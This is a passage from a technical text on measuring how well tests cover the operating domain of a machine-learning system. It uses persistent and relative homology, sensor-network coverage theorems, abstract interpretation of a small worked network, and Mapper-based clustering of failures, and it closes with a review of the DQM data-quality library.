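The fourth step needs some care because many loops can run around the same gap, and the software may return an unnecessarily long one. The last point in the gap that the growing balls cover is more useful for placing a new test, because it is farther from the existing tests than any other point nearby. If the axes are named operating parameters, the point's coordinates describe the new test directly. In a latent space, a decoder must first turn the coordinates into an input.

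### The nerve theorem

The procedure relies on the nerve theorem, which *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology* (de Silva and Ghrist, 2007) states for any collection of sets, not only balls. A cover is good if every set in it, and every non-empty overlap of finitely many of the sets, is contractible, meaning it can shrink to a point within itself. By the theorem, the Čech complex of a good cover is homotopy equivalent to the union of the sets.

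Balls in Euclidean space satisfy the condition because they and their overlaps are convex. Other sets may not satisfy it. For example, two arcs that together make a circle overlap in two separate places, so their overlap is not contractible. Their complex is two points joined by an edge, which has no loop, although the circle has one. The same problem can arise when a tester cuts an excluded area, such as the central island of a roundabout, out of every ball. Restricting the balls to a square does not cause this problem, because the pieces are still convex.

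The Rips complex, which uses only pairwise distances, can contain a false hole and miss a real one. De Silva and Ghrist describe six points evenly spaced around a circle whose diameter is slightly more than the distance threshold. Each point is connected to every other point except the one opposite, and the filled triangles form the surface of an octahedron. The complex therefore has β₂ = 1, an enclosed void, which no region of a flat plane can have. It also has β₁ = 0, so it misses the small gap in the middle of the circle.

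They also prove a bound on the error. In the plane, the Rips complex at threshold α lies inside the Čech complex at radius α/√3, or about 0.577α. In any number of dimensions, radius α/√2 is enough. So if a tester builds the Rips complex at threshold α and uses a covering radius of at least α/√3, every filled triangle is completely covered.

### A grid of 25 tests

The figures in this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results. The domain is the unit square from the two-parameter camera example. Twenty-five tests form a grid at the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on each axis. The inputs farthest from any test are at the centres of the 16 cells, half a cell diagonal from the nearest tests, so the grid covers the square once the radius reaches 0.25/√2, or about 0.177.

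The table compares β₀ and β₁ of the Čech complex for two incomplete versions of the grid. One lacks only the test at the centre, (0.5, 0.5). The other lacks the two right-hand columns, at distances 0.75 and 1, leaving 15 tests.

| Radius | Full grid | Centre missing | Two columns missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 25, 0 | 24, 0 | 15, 0 |
| 0.125 to just under 0.177 | 1, 16 | 1, 13 | 1, 8 |
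| 0.177 to just under 0.25 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0.25 and above | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

At radius 0.125, neighbouring balls touch and the sides of the cells appear as edges. There are no triangles yet, so β₁ is the number of edges, minus the number of tests, plus the number of connected pieces. For the full grid this is 40 − 25 + 1 = 16, one loop per cell. Removing the centre test also removes its four edges, which gives 36 − 24 + 1 = 13, one loop for each of the twelve ordinary cells and one larger loop. At 0.177, the balls at the corners of each ordinary cell meet in its middle and the small loops close.

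The larger loop stays open until the radius reaches 0.25. The four tests nearest the missing central test, at (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25), (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75), are each 0.25 from it, so at that radius their balls meet at (0.5, 0.5) and close the loop. The procedure thus finds the gap and gives (0.5, 0.5) as the position for a new test.

At radius 0.2, the gap is about 1.1% of the square. It lies in the four cells around the centre, each with an area of 0.0625. The quarter-discs at each cell's three remaining corners have a total area of 0.0942, but because they overlap, they cover only 0.0597. This leaves an area of about 0.0028 uncovered in each cell, or 0.011 in all four.

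The loss of the two columns is far more serious. A disc of radius 0.2 centred on the last remaining column, at 0.5, extends √(0.04 − h²) to the right at a height h above or below its centre. Every height is within 0.125 of a row of tests, and the discs extend 0.186 to the right on average over the height of the square. They therefore cover an area of 0.186 in the right-hand half, which has an area of 0.5, and leave 0.314 uncovered, about 31% of the square.

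Requirement B, which applies when the scaled distance is at least 0.75, now has no tests. At radius 0.2, no disc reaches beyond 0.7, so the requirement's strip is entirely uncovered. Yet the Betti numbers are 1 and 0, the same as for the full grid. Looking at more scales does not help, because there is no loop at any radius from 0.177 upwards, although the tests do not cover the whole square until the radius reaches √(0.5² + 0.125²), or about 0.515.

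The homology is correct, because no ring of tests surrounds the empty area. Nothing in the calculation so far specifies where the domain ends.

### Adding the boundary

The simplest remedy is to include the four sides of the square in the structure. The sides don't count as tests and cover only themselves. Each side is a line segment and therefore convex, so the nerve theorem still applies to the sides together with the discs, once the discs are cut off at the edges of the square.

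With the two columns missing, adding the square's sides completes a ring around the empty area. The discs form the ring's left edge and the square's sides form the other three, so β₁ rises to 1. With the full grid, the discs already fill the square, so adding its sides leaves β₁ at 0.

| Tests, at radius 0.2 | Uncovered | Tests of B | β₁, tests only | β₁, with boundary | Relative H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
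| Full grid | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Centre missing | 1.1% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two columns missing | 31% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same method works in d dimensions. By Alexander duality, the number of separate uncovered regions equals the Betti number β_{d−1} of the union of the covered region and the domain's boundary. With three parameters, for example, adding the boundary turns a gap against one face of the domain into an enclosed void, which adds 1 to β₂.

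The last column of the table shows relative homology. In ordinary homology, a set of triangles counts as a two-dimensional cycle only if it has no rim, like the surface of a ball. Relative homology ignores whatever lies in the boundary, so a set of triangles also counts if its whole rim lies there. A sheet of triangles that fills the square is therefore a relative cycle. This is like gathering the rim of a drumskin into a single point, which turns the skin into a closed bag with a void inside.

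*Persistent Homology and Applied Homotopy Theory* (2020) states that, for a connected domain in the plane, the relative group H₂ has rank 1 for the whole domain and rank 0 if any part is missing. A relative cycle is therefore evidence of coverage, and a gap anywhere, in the middle or at the edge, removes it. This differs from counting holes in a point cloud, where a loop is evidence of a gap and the absence of loops is inconclusive.

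The table also shows that when a whole requirement region is empty, either method adds little to a simple count, which would have shown that B had zero tests. In two dimensions, the tester can also easily estimate the uncovered area by drawing 10,000 random points in the square and checking how far each is from the nearest test. For the missing columns this would give 31%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Homology is better for finding small gaps. A gap with 0.01% of the area has a 37% chance of containing none of the 10,000 points, but an exact complex with the boundary included will show it.

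### The de Silva–Ghrist coverage criterion

Relative homology became a test for coverage in work on networks of small sensors scattered over an area. Each sensor monitors a disc around itself, and the question is whether the discs cover everything. The sensors do not know their positions, only which other sensors are within radio range. In de Silva and Ghrist, *Coordinate-Free Coverage in Sensor Networks with Controlled Boundaries via Homology*, a theorem for the plane makes these assumptions:

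- Every sensor can identify all others within a broadcast radius r_b.
- Every sensor covers a disc of radius r_c, where r_c ≥ r_b/√3.
- The domain is bounded and connected, and its boundary is a single closed chain of straight segments with a sensor, called a fence node, at every vertex.
- Each fence node knows its two neighbours along the boundary, and both are within r_b.

Let R be the Rips complex of all the sensors at threshold r_b, and let F be the loop formed by the fence nodes and the edges between them. The discs cover the whole domain if H₂(R, F) contains a class [α] whose boundary ∂α is not zero. Such a class exists if some set of filled triangles in R has the fence as its boundary.

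The proof first uses the condition on r_c to show that the discs cover every filled triangle. The corners of an acute triangle with sides of at most r_b are all within r_b/√3 of a common centre, and other triangles are easier to cover. If some point of the domain were uncovered, then no triangle could contain it. But the fence winds around that point, and a sheet of triangles that fills a loop must pass over every point the loop winds around, so the discs must cover the whole domain.

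The condition on ∂α rules out false positives. A phantom octahedron like the one above is a closed surface, so it may still produce a class in H₂(R, F), but it has no rim and therefore doesn't fill in the fence or prove coverage. The class that does prove coverage need not be unique, as *Failure Filtrations for Fenced Sensor Networks* (2011) points out. De Silva and Ghrist use this to switch off redundant sensors, since the sensors at the corners of the triangles in any suitable α cover the domain by themselves. A tester could use the same result to choose a smaller set of tests for repeated runs without losing coverage at the chosen radius.

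The criterion is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, so a failed check does not establish that there is a gap. For the full grid with a covering radius of 0.2, r_b can be at most 0.2√3, or about 0.346. The cell diagonals are 0.354 long, so they do not appear as edges, no triangle is filled, and the criterion fails even though the discs cover everything. It succeeds once the radius reaches 0.354/√3, about 0.204, although a radius of 0.177 is enough for coverage.

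The theorem does not apply when the two columns are missing, because seven of the 16 boundary tests are gone and the two ends of the remaining boundary, at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), are 1 apart. Unlike the sides of the square added as lines, fence nodes are real sensors that cover their surroundings, so a tester who wants to use the theorem as stated must first run tests all along the edge of the domain.

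De Silva and Ghrist call the coverage problem trivial when the positions are known, and testers usually know them. With coordinates, a tester can build the Čech complex, add the boundary, and avoid the Rips complex's loss of precision. The theorem is more useful to testers as an account of what coverage requires. It may also help when a tester has pairwise distances but no usable coordinates, provided the points lie in a Euclidean domain of known dimension.

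### Domains without a fence of tests

The 2007 theorem removes the need for a controlled boundary and works in any dimension d. Each sensor detects only whether the boundary is within a distance r_f, and the sensors that detect it form the fence set. Each sensor also picks up a strong signal from others within r_s and a weak one from others within a larger radius r_w. The radii must satisfy r_c ≥ r_s/√2 and r_w ≥ r_s√10. In the plane, the smaller bounds r_s/√3 and r_s√(13/3) are enough. The domain must stay connected after a strip along its boundary is removed, and the boundary must not be too wrinkled.

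The criterion compares two relative groups, H_d(R_s, F_s) for the strong signal and H_d(R_w, F_w) for the weak one. A class must exist at r_s and still be non-zero at r_w. The criterion uses a second radius because false classes arise near the edge. For example, four fence nodes can form a narrow loop joined to one interior node. The four triangles between the loop and that node have their outer boundary in the fence, so they count as a relative cycle without covering the domain. When the radius grows, the loop's diagonals appear and fill it in, and the false class vanishes.

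However, the theorem guarantees coverage only outside the strip along the boundary. In the plane, this strip is r_f + r_s/2 wide. On the full grid, r_s has to be at least 0.354 for the diagonals to appear. Even if r_f is zero, so that only tests exactly on the edge belong to the fence, the strip is 0.177 wide and the guarantee covers an inner square with sides of 0.646. That square contains 42% of the domain and only 19% of the strip for requirement B. Leaving out the boundary strip matters a great deal in safety work because the extreme conditions of an ODD lie along its edges, and requirements are often written for those conditions.

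The edges of the domain cause similar problems for other methods. For balls around random points, Penrose (2021) notes that the probability of covering a smaller region well inside the domain was worked out in the 1980s, because boundary effects don't arise there, but that coverage of the entire region had not been studied systematically. The grid illustrates part of the reason, since a test on a side has half of its disc outside the domain and a test at a corner has three quarters outside.

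Cavanna, Gardner and Sheehy (2015) later relaxed the conditions on the boundary's shape in *Generalized Coverage in Homological Sensor Networks*, replacing smoothness with a condition on connected pieces. In their slides for *Sensors and Samples*, they require that the part of the domain farther than 4α from the boundary has the same pieces as the part farther than 2α, where α is the covering radius. If the rank of the relative homology that survives from the smaller scale to the larger one equals the number of pieces, the tests cover everything farther than 2α from the boundary. Their algorithm therefore needs the number of pieces as an input.

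The 5 by 5 grid does not meet the condition. With α = 0.2, the condition requires points at least 0.8 from the boundary, but even the centre of the square is only 0.5 from it. The theorem suits test sets whose radius is small compared with the domain. The 2015 summary also wrongly describes the original criterion as necessary but not sufficient. The theorems, including the new one, show that it is sufficient, and the full grid at radius 0.2 shows that the planar version is not necessary.

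*When and Why the Topological Coverage Criterion Works* (Cavanna, Gardner and Sheehy, 2017) extends the result to sensors with different radii and to k-coverage, which requires every point to be within range of at least k sensors. Allowing different radii is useful for testing because a test result may generalize further in some conditions than in others, and k-coverage is useful because a single test is weak evidence.

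### One test is enough to close a hole

Adding a test at (0.5, 0.5) restores the full grid and closes the hole left by the missing centre. The uncovered patch extends no more than 0.083 from the centre, so at radius 0.2 a single test anywhere within about 0.11 of the centre covers the whole patch.

Once the hole has closed, the homology is the same whether there is one test near the centre or a thousand, and whether the network passed or failed. A closed hole shows only that the region has been tested at least once, within the chosen distance.

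A k-coverage requirement makes this less extreme. With k = 2, the full grid no longer passes at radius 0.2, because neighbouring tests are 0.25 apart, so an input at the position of a test is within range of only that test. Passing would need a radius of 0.25 or a denser grid. Even so, k only sets a minimum number of tests within range of each input.

### Choosing the scale

A tester can close any hole without running more tests by increasing the radius. With the same tests, the hole at the missing centre is present at a radius of 0.2 and gone at 0.25. The radius therefore has to come from evidence about how far a result at one input applies to nearby inputs, such as a certified radius, and the tester should fix it before looking at the holes. Reporting the smallest radius that covers the whole domain also helps, because a reader who trusts a different radius can compare the two. This smallest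 radius is 0.177 for the full grid, 0.25 without the centre and 0.515 without the two columns.

In most applications of persistent homology, analysts treat long-lived holes as real and short-lived ones as noise. Fasy and colleagues (2013) developed confidence sets for persistence records to make this distinction statistically. Dismissing short-lived holes is risky when measuring coverage. The 16 small loops of the full grid live only from 0.125 to 0.177, so an analyst might well dismiss them. But if the evidence supports a radius of only 0.15, they mark 16 real gaps with a combined area of about 4.9% of the square. A hole's lifetime measures how sensitive it is to the choice of radius, not whether it needs tests. Confidence sets also assume random sampling, but testers usually choose at least some of their tests deliberately.

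De Silva and Ghrist give a bound that is useful when the scale is uncertain. If a loop in the Rips complex passes through N sensors, every point that it winds around lies within (r_b/2)/sin(π/N) of one of them. They propose using the bound to repair holes by increasing the range of those sensors. With N = 4 and r_b = 0.354, as for the missing centre, the formula gives 0.25, which is exactly the radius at which the hole closes. A tester can't increase a covering radius at will, but can use the bound to put an upper limit on the depth of a gap when only the length of the loop around it is known.

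### Small errors and bad records

Measurements of operating conditions are never exact, so the recorded positions of the tests contain small errors. If no error exceeds δ, a ball of radius r around a test's recorded position lies inside the ball of radius r + δ around its true position, and vice versa. The radii at which pieces and loops appear and disappear therefore shift by at most δ, although a loop with a lifetime of 2δ or less may vanish from the record or appear in it.

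A tester can therefore choose a radius that leaves a margin for errors in the recorded positions. The full grid covers the square at a radius of 0.177, so at 0.2 it still covers the square even if every test's recorded position is off by up to 0.023, roughly a tenth of the spacing. At 0.18, errors of 0.01 could open gaps that don't appear in the recorded positions. In *Coverage Criterion in Sensor Networks Stable under Perturbation*, Hiraoka and Kusano (2014) derived a version of the relative criterion that remains valid when the sensors move slightly.

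None of this protects against one large error. Blumberg, Gal and colleagues (2012) warn that a small proportion of bad samples can change persistent homology arbitrarily. Suppose somebody runs a test at (0.5, 0.05) but records it as (0.5, 0.5). The false record closes the hole at the centre, even though all the other records are correct. A misplaced point usually makes coverage look better than it is, because extra points fill gaps. Testers can guard against this by removing each test in turn and recomputing, or by requiring two-fold coverage, so that no single record can close a gap.

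### When tests recover the shape of the domain

The domain itself may have holes, as the set of possible car positions on a roundabout does. A tester might then want to know whether the tests are dense enough to reproduce the domain's shape. *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004) gives conditions for this when the domain is a smooth, closed shape in Euclidean space, such as a circle or the surface of a ball.

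Their conditions depend on a number τ, the farthest M can be thickened in every perpendicular direction before the thickened shape runs into itself. A small τ means that M bends sharply somewhere or nearly touches itself. For a circle, τ is the radius, but with two concentric circles, the gap between them also limits τ. If every point of M is within ε/2 of a sample, and ε < τ√(3/5), then the balls of radius ε around the samples have the same homology as M.

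For a circular lane with a radius of 20 metres, τ is 20 and ε must be below about 15.5 metres. Every position on the lane must then be within about 7.7 metres of a test, and nine evenly spaced tests achieve this. Random tests are much less efficient. For n independent samples drawn uniformly from M, Niyogi and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires ε < τ/2 and

n > β₁(log β₂ + log(1/δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. In this formula, β₁ and β₂ are not Betti numbers but constants that grow with the size of M and shrink as ε increases. With ε close to 10 metres and δ = 0.05, they are about 25 and 50 for the circular lane, and the formula asks for about 175 tests. Fewer would often do, since this is a worst-case bound.

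The theorem assumes that the samples are dense, so a tester can infer the correct homology from good coverage, but not the reverse. The disc around a single test has one piece and no holes, just like the whole unit square. For the roundabout, a ring of tests around the inner lane would reproduce the single loop while leaving the outer lane empty. Later results relax the assumptions. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) covers noisy samples, including some that are not close to the shape, and other work extends the theory to domains with edges and corners. Even with these extensions, matching Betti numbers do not prove coverage.

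### Computational cost and learned covers

The number of possible simplices rises steeply with the number of tests and the dimension. A thousand tests can form up to about 166 million triangles and 41 billion tetrahedra. Niyogi and colleagues point out that the actual number is much smaller, because balls of radius ε share a point only if their centres are within 2ε of one another. This reduction shrinks as the software increases the radius to track holes at larger scales. The relative criterion requires more computation because it uses homology in the full dimension of the domain. For six parameters, the software has to handle simplices with seven or more corners.

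In *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation*, Scoccola, Lim and Harrington (2025) measured how many points and simplices various methods need before a complex shows the correct homology over a given share of its scales. To do so over half the scales for a three-dimensional sphere, the Rips complex needed 184 points and 1.7 billion simplices. The alpha complex, which keeps only simplices from a triangulation of the points and has the same homology as the union of balls, needed 34 points and about 1,500 simplices. It is probably the best choice for a domain with two or three named parameters, but it becomes impractical as dimensions are added, and it ran out of memory on a set of video data.

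Scoccola and colleagues propose learning the cover instead of using balls of one radius. Their algorithm, ShapeDiscover, divides the data into a few overlapping patches and adjusts them by gradient descent, favouring small, connected patches with short boundaries. The patches replace the balls, and their overlaps determine the complex. On the video data, at the stricter of two targets, ShapeDiscover needed 52 patches and about 290,000 simplices, compared with 283 points and 270 million simplices for Rips. For the three-dimensional sphere at a share of one half, however, a method based on selected landmark points needed fewer simplices than ShapeDiscover, 9,400 compared with 16,000.

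This affects test adequacy as well as the speed of the second step. The patches cover the data points by construction, so a tester learns nothing by checking whether they do. They have no defined extent in the space between the points, and no common radius that a tester could compare with evidence about the network. By default, the algorithm starts from a graph that links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours, however far away they are. When the centre is missing, 24 tests remain, and the graph links each of them to more than half of the others, including some on the far side of the gap.

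Scoccola and colleagues also acknowledge that learned covers often contain spurious overlaps, and they do not guarantee that these covers recover the correct shape. Standard methods such as Rips do have that guarantee under suitable conditions. A tester with a very large dataset can still use a learned cover to find the data's main clusters and loops and decide where to look more closely. The tester then needs to run the coverage check on that part of the domain, using balls of a justified radius and an explicit boundary.

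## Published metrics that combine data coverage with model behaviour

The homology of a test set is the same whether the network passes or fails, so several proposals add information about the network. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis wrote for EASA, bases the assessment of data completeness on both the ODD and the trained model. Developers can use the ODD to specify in advance what data they need, then use the model's results to adjust the dataset.

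### Two proposals for a joint metric

The two papers that deal most directly with topological coverage share an author, Faouzi Adjed, a research engineer at the French institute IRT SystemX. The first, which Adjed and colleagues published in *Neural Computing and Applications*, couples algebraic topology, formal methods and safety requirements "toward a new coverage metric for artificial intelligence models", according to its title.

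Topology can reveal gaps between points, formal methods can prove how a network behaves over a whole region, and requirements define which regions matter and which outputs are acceptable. These components alone do not determine a formula, so anyone reproducing or judging a score that combines them also needs to know which points form the complex and at what scale, which formal method is used to analyse the network, and how the score counts regions where the analysis is inconclusive.

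Fakhouri and colleagues presented the second paper in November 2024 at a workshop on AI trustworthiness. They assess a dataset and a classification model as a pair, using topological data analysis to identify underrepresented regions and areas of potential risk. Their abstract reports experimental evidence that the method is effective and easy to interpret, but gives no numbers and does not define a score.

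| | Adjed and colleagues | Fakhouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they assess | AI models | A dataset together with a classifier |
| Tools | Algebraic topology and formal methods | Topological data analysis |
| Output | A coverage metric | Underrepresented regions and areas of potential risk |
| Safety requirements | One of the three components | Absent from the abstract |

A region can be underrepresented without being a hole. In the grid example, a single test near the centre closed the hole, but the centre would still be underrepresented if there were thousands of tests elsewhere. A method that detects sparse data can therefore find problems that homology at a fixed radius misses. It also needs requirements for how much data each region should have. Without them, a tester could treat missing data for a rare but dangerous condition as no more serious than missing data for a harmless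 one.

Unlike input-space coverage, both approaches require testers to repeat part of their work when developers retrain the network, even if the test inputs have not changed. Any proofs about the old version no longer apply, and neither does an assessment of the dataset and classifier as a pair.

*Topological Parallax* also compares a trained model with a dataset, by checking whether the two have similar geometric structure at several scales. For example, if the valid inputs form a ring, a model that is as confident about inputs in the middle as about those on the ring has a different shape from the data. The paper argues, with proofs and examples, that a model needs this kind of similarity to interpolate reliably between known inputs. Because the comparison depends on the reference dataset, a good match doesn't help a tester find conditions that the dataset omits.

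### Building the complex from passed tests

The simplest way to include the network's behaviour is to leave failed tests out of the complex. Suppose a network fails only the centre test in the earlier 5 by 5 grid. By the same calculation as before, at a radius of 0.2 the complex on all 25 tests has no loop, while the complex on the 24 passed tests has one. Comparing the two shows that the middle of the square has been tested and that the network failed there. With only the second complex, the tester could not tell whether the network had failed at the centre or had not been tested there.

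At a radius of 0.25, the loop closes and the failed input counts as covered by successful tests. If a failed test lies within the covering radius of a passed one, the radius is too large to claim that success carries over that far. Testers should therefore check every failure against the radius before calculating coverage from passed tests.

*A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) develops a related idea for recorded driving, where each point is a state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

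1. It identifies the recorded trajectories that reach an unsafe state, and extracts the potentially safe states from the data.
2. It builds an α-shape on those states. An α-shape is an outline of a set of points that can follow dents and holes, depending on a chosen scale α.
3. It replays the data to check whether the vehicle stays inside the shape from one moment to the next. The property it looks for is almost forward invariance, which means that a vehicle that starts inside the set hardly ever leaves it.

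The paper uses α-shapes because covering the states with pieces of a fixed size δ tends to include far too much space when the data are sparse. It also adopts two measures of how well the data cover the set.

The third step provides evidence about behaviour that measures of spread cannot. If 3,000 independent transitions all stay inside the shape, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of leaving it is below 0.1%, because a true chance of 0.1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Successive moments of one drive are not independent, so a real dataset needs many more transitions to support the same claim. The shape comes from states that the vehicle visited, so the tester still has to compare it with the ODD to find conditions that the vehicle should handle but never met.

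### Abstract interpretation

Passing tests does not prove that a network behaves correctly on inputs between the tested ones. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, describes a safety property as a claim that nothing bad ever happens. A single bad execution disproves it, but proving it by testing requires exhaustive tests. Formal methods offer another way to prove such a property. For neural networks, researchers often use abstract interpretation, which follows a whole set of inputs through a program at once, using a simplified description of the set.

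Like the requirements discussed earlier, the property has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. According to *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025), engineers typically encode the precondition as a geometric shape, such as a convex polytope, which is a region with flat sides and no dents. The simplest shape is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input.

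The following network is invented, and its figures are calculated from the definitions. It belongs to the camera system from the earlier examples, where x₁ is the scaled distance to an object and x₂ the scaled illumination. It has two ReLU units, which each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero:

a = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁ + 0.4)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.4)

The output is s = a − b, and the system reports the object if s is at least 0.15. In a test at a distance of 0.85 and an illumination of 0.5, a is 0.55 and b is 0.05, so s is 0.5 and the system passes.

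Suppose the tester wants to know whether the system also reports the object everywhere in a box around this test, where x₁ runs from 0.8 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6. The whole box lies inside the region for requirement B. The value of a is lowest in the least light and at the greatest distance, where it is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.3. It is highest in the opposite corner, at 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8. The weighted sum for b runs from −0.1 to 0.2, so b runs from 0 to 0.2. Throughout the box, s is therefore at least the lowest a minus the highest b, which is 0.1.

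This is below 0.15, so the calculation does not prove the requirement. But the network does report the object everywhere in the box, where the true range of s is 0.3 to 0.6. The calculated interval for s is too wide because it combines the lowest a, which occurs only in dim light, with the highest b, which occurs only in bright light. Splitting the box at an illumination of 0.5 removes enough of this error to complete the proof.

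| Range of values | Whole box | Illumination 0.4 to 0.5 | Illumination 0.5 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| b | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Bounds on s | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Proves s ≥ 0.15? | No | Yes | Yes |

The intervals may be wider than necessary, but they contain every value that the network can produce. The bounds on the two halves are therefore a proof for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box, which no number of tests could provide.

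Splitting the box does not help if the network fails on an input inside it. If the box extended down to an illumination of 0.2, it would include the input (0.9, 0.2), where both units output zero and the system misses the object. The piece containing that input would remain unproved however finely the tester divided the box. Running the network on that input would reveal the failure.

Splitting also takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each input gives four boxes for two inputs and 2¹⁰⁰ boxes for 100 pixels. More complex shapes can reduce the need for splitting. For example, a polytope can represent the fact that a and b both rise with illumination, but each step then takes longer to compute.

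*A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* calls for checks over volumes because some safety-related systems need error rates of around 10⁻⁵ or lower. It argues that good development processes and runtime monitors will not be enough to reach such rates. Showing an error rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent random tests without a failure, and these would not show where any remaining errors might be.

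### What a combined score counts

Abstract interpretation leaves some regions undecided, so a metric that uses it has to specify how to score them. Suppose a tester divides the region for requirement B into 20 boxes of equal size and runs one test in each. The analysis proves the postcondition in 12 boxes, the network fails the test in three, and in the other five the test passes but the analysis is inconclusive.

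The tester could then report 100% coverage, because every box contains a test, or 75%, because the tester has either proved the requirement or found a violation in 15 boxes. Both figures measure how much the tester has examined. The requirement is proved for only 60% of the region, so a safety document that gives a percentage without defining it could mislead readers about how much is known to be correct.

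The scores also respond differently to improvements. A more precise analysis might prove the five undecided boxes and raise the last figure to 85% without any change to the network or the tests. If the developers fixed the three failures, the first figure would stay at 100%, and the last would rise only if the analysis could prove the previously failed boxes for the new network. The most useful report therefore gives separate totals for proved, failed and undecided boxes, and the locations of the failures.

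### Mapper and the search for groups of errors

When a network fails many tests, developers want to know whether the failures have a common cause. Mapper, an algorithm from topological data analysis, can help by turning a dataset into a graph of overlapping clusters. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the underlying construction, in which each set in a cover of the data becomes a vertex and an edge joins any two sets that overlap. The Čech complex uses the same idea, with balls instead of clusters of data.

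1. The analyst chooses a filter, a function that assigns a number to each data point, such as the size of the network's error.
2. The analyst divides the range of the filter into overlapping intervals.
3. Within each interval, a clustering method groups the points that lie close together in the input or latent space.
4. Each cluster becomes a vertex, and two vertices are joined if their clusters share a point.

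Here is an invented example with eight test images. For simplicity, each has a single latent coordinate, and its error is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct answer.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Error | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

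The analyst uses the error as the filter, with one interval from 0 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 1, and groups images whose positions are within 0.1 of each other. The lower interval gives the clusters {A, B, C} and {F, G}, and the upper one gives {C, D, E} and {G, H}. The graph connects the two clusters that share image C and the two that share G. It therefore has two separate pieces, each running from images the network handles well to images it gets wrong. D and E seem to belong to one kind of failure and H to another, and the overall error rate would not show this difference.

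Leo Carlsson and colleagues developed this use of Mapper in *Fibers of Failure* (2020), which groups a model's inputs by prediction error to classify how it fails. Méric described a similar approach in *Topological Data Analysis for AI certification* (2026), a seminar talk on her internship at the French defence and aerospace company Thales. She applied Mapper to the latent spaces of a network that recognises handwritten digits, to highlight clusters of wrong predictions and look for their sources in the data or the network's architecture. The talk's summary describes a link between these clusters and the topological features of the Mapper graph as expected, not established.

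Other tools group inputs for the same general purpose. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory holds a patent, *Machine Learning Model Explanation Apparatus and Methods*, on a version of Mapper with a cover designed for a model's predictions. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can be applied to a model whose internal workings are secret. *TopoMap* (2025) automatically groups test inputs by their features into regions on a map. One of its experiments ran the test inputs in each cluster against mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a network. The results show which clusters "kill" which mutants, meaning that the cluster's tests detect the alteration.

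These methods help diagnose failures, but they do not measure test adequacy. If nobody had tested F, G and H in the eight-image example, the graph would have a single piece containing one kind of failure, with no sign that a second kind was missing. Mapper covers the range of the filter and groups whatever data it receives, so every data point belongs to a cluster. It has no description of the domain to compare the data with.

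The groups also depend on the analyst's choices. If the clustering joined images up to 0.65 apart, D, E and H would form one cluster, and the two kinds of failure would look like one. A tester can still use a cluster of errors to decide where to add tests and then check coverage of that area with balls of a justified radius.

### Coverage in the IRT SystemX library

Testers who want ready-made software could use DQM, an open-source Python library that IRT SystemX developed with Atos and CEA in the French research programme Confiance.ai. The paper *DQM* (Chaouche, Randon and colleagues, 2024) divides the library's metrics into those that use only the data and those that also use a model's outputs. Adjed co-wrote the paper, which the group presented at the same workshop as Fakhouri and colleagues.

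The library's documentation does not list a topological coverage measure. For version 1, IRT SystemX's *Welcome to dqm-ml's documentation* lists these four types of metric:

- Completeness is the share of expected values that are filled in.
- Representativeness compares the distribution of the data with a specified one, for instance by a chi-squared or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
- Diversity concerns whether the dataset contains all the information that the specification requires, and uses measures such as the Gini–Simpson index.
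- Domain gap is the difference between two sets of images, and is the only one of the four that depends on a model.

IRT SystemX's *DQM*, which announced the library, also gives "data-model coverage" as an example of a system-dependent metric, but the documentation contains no metric of that name. A release candidate for version 2 appeared in 2026, and the metrics listed for it in the European Trustworthy AI Association's *DQM-ML* do not include a topological measure either. DQM-ML's *Metrics Guide* lists new measures of image quality, such as brightness and sharpness, but the diversity metrics remain only in the older version for now.

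A dataset can score well on several of these metrics and still leave most of the domain empty. Suppose a tester places 100 tests at equal intervals along the diagonal of the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every value is filled in, so completeness is 100%. Distance and illumination are each evenly spread, so both pass a check for a uniform distribution. But with a covering radius of 0.1, the tests cover only about 26% of the square. Homology with the boundary included would give β₁ = 2, one loop around the empty area on each side of the diagonal.

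The Gini–Simpson index has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high when a dataset lacks a whole category. The index is the chance that two randomly drawn items belong to different categories, and equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. With five equally common lighting conditions, it is 0.8. Removing all the night images and keeping the other four conditions equally common only lowers it to 0.75. Domain gap can miss the same problem, because two datasets that both lack night images may be almost identical.

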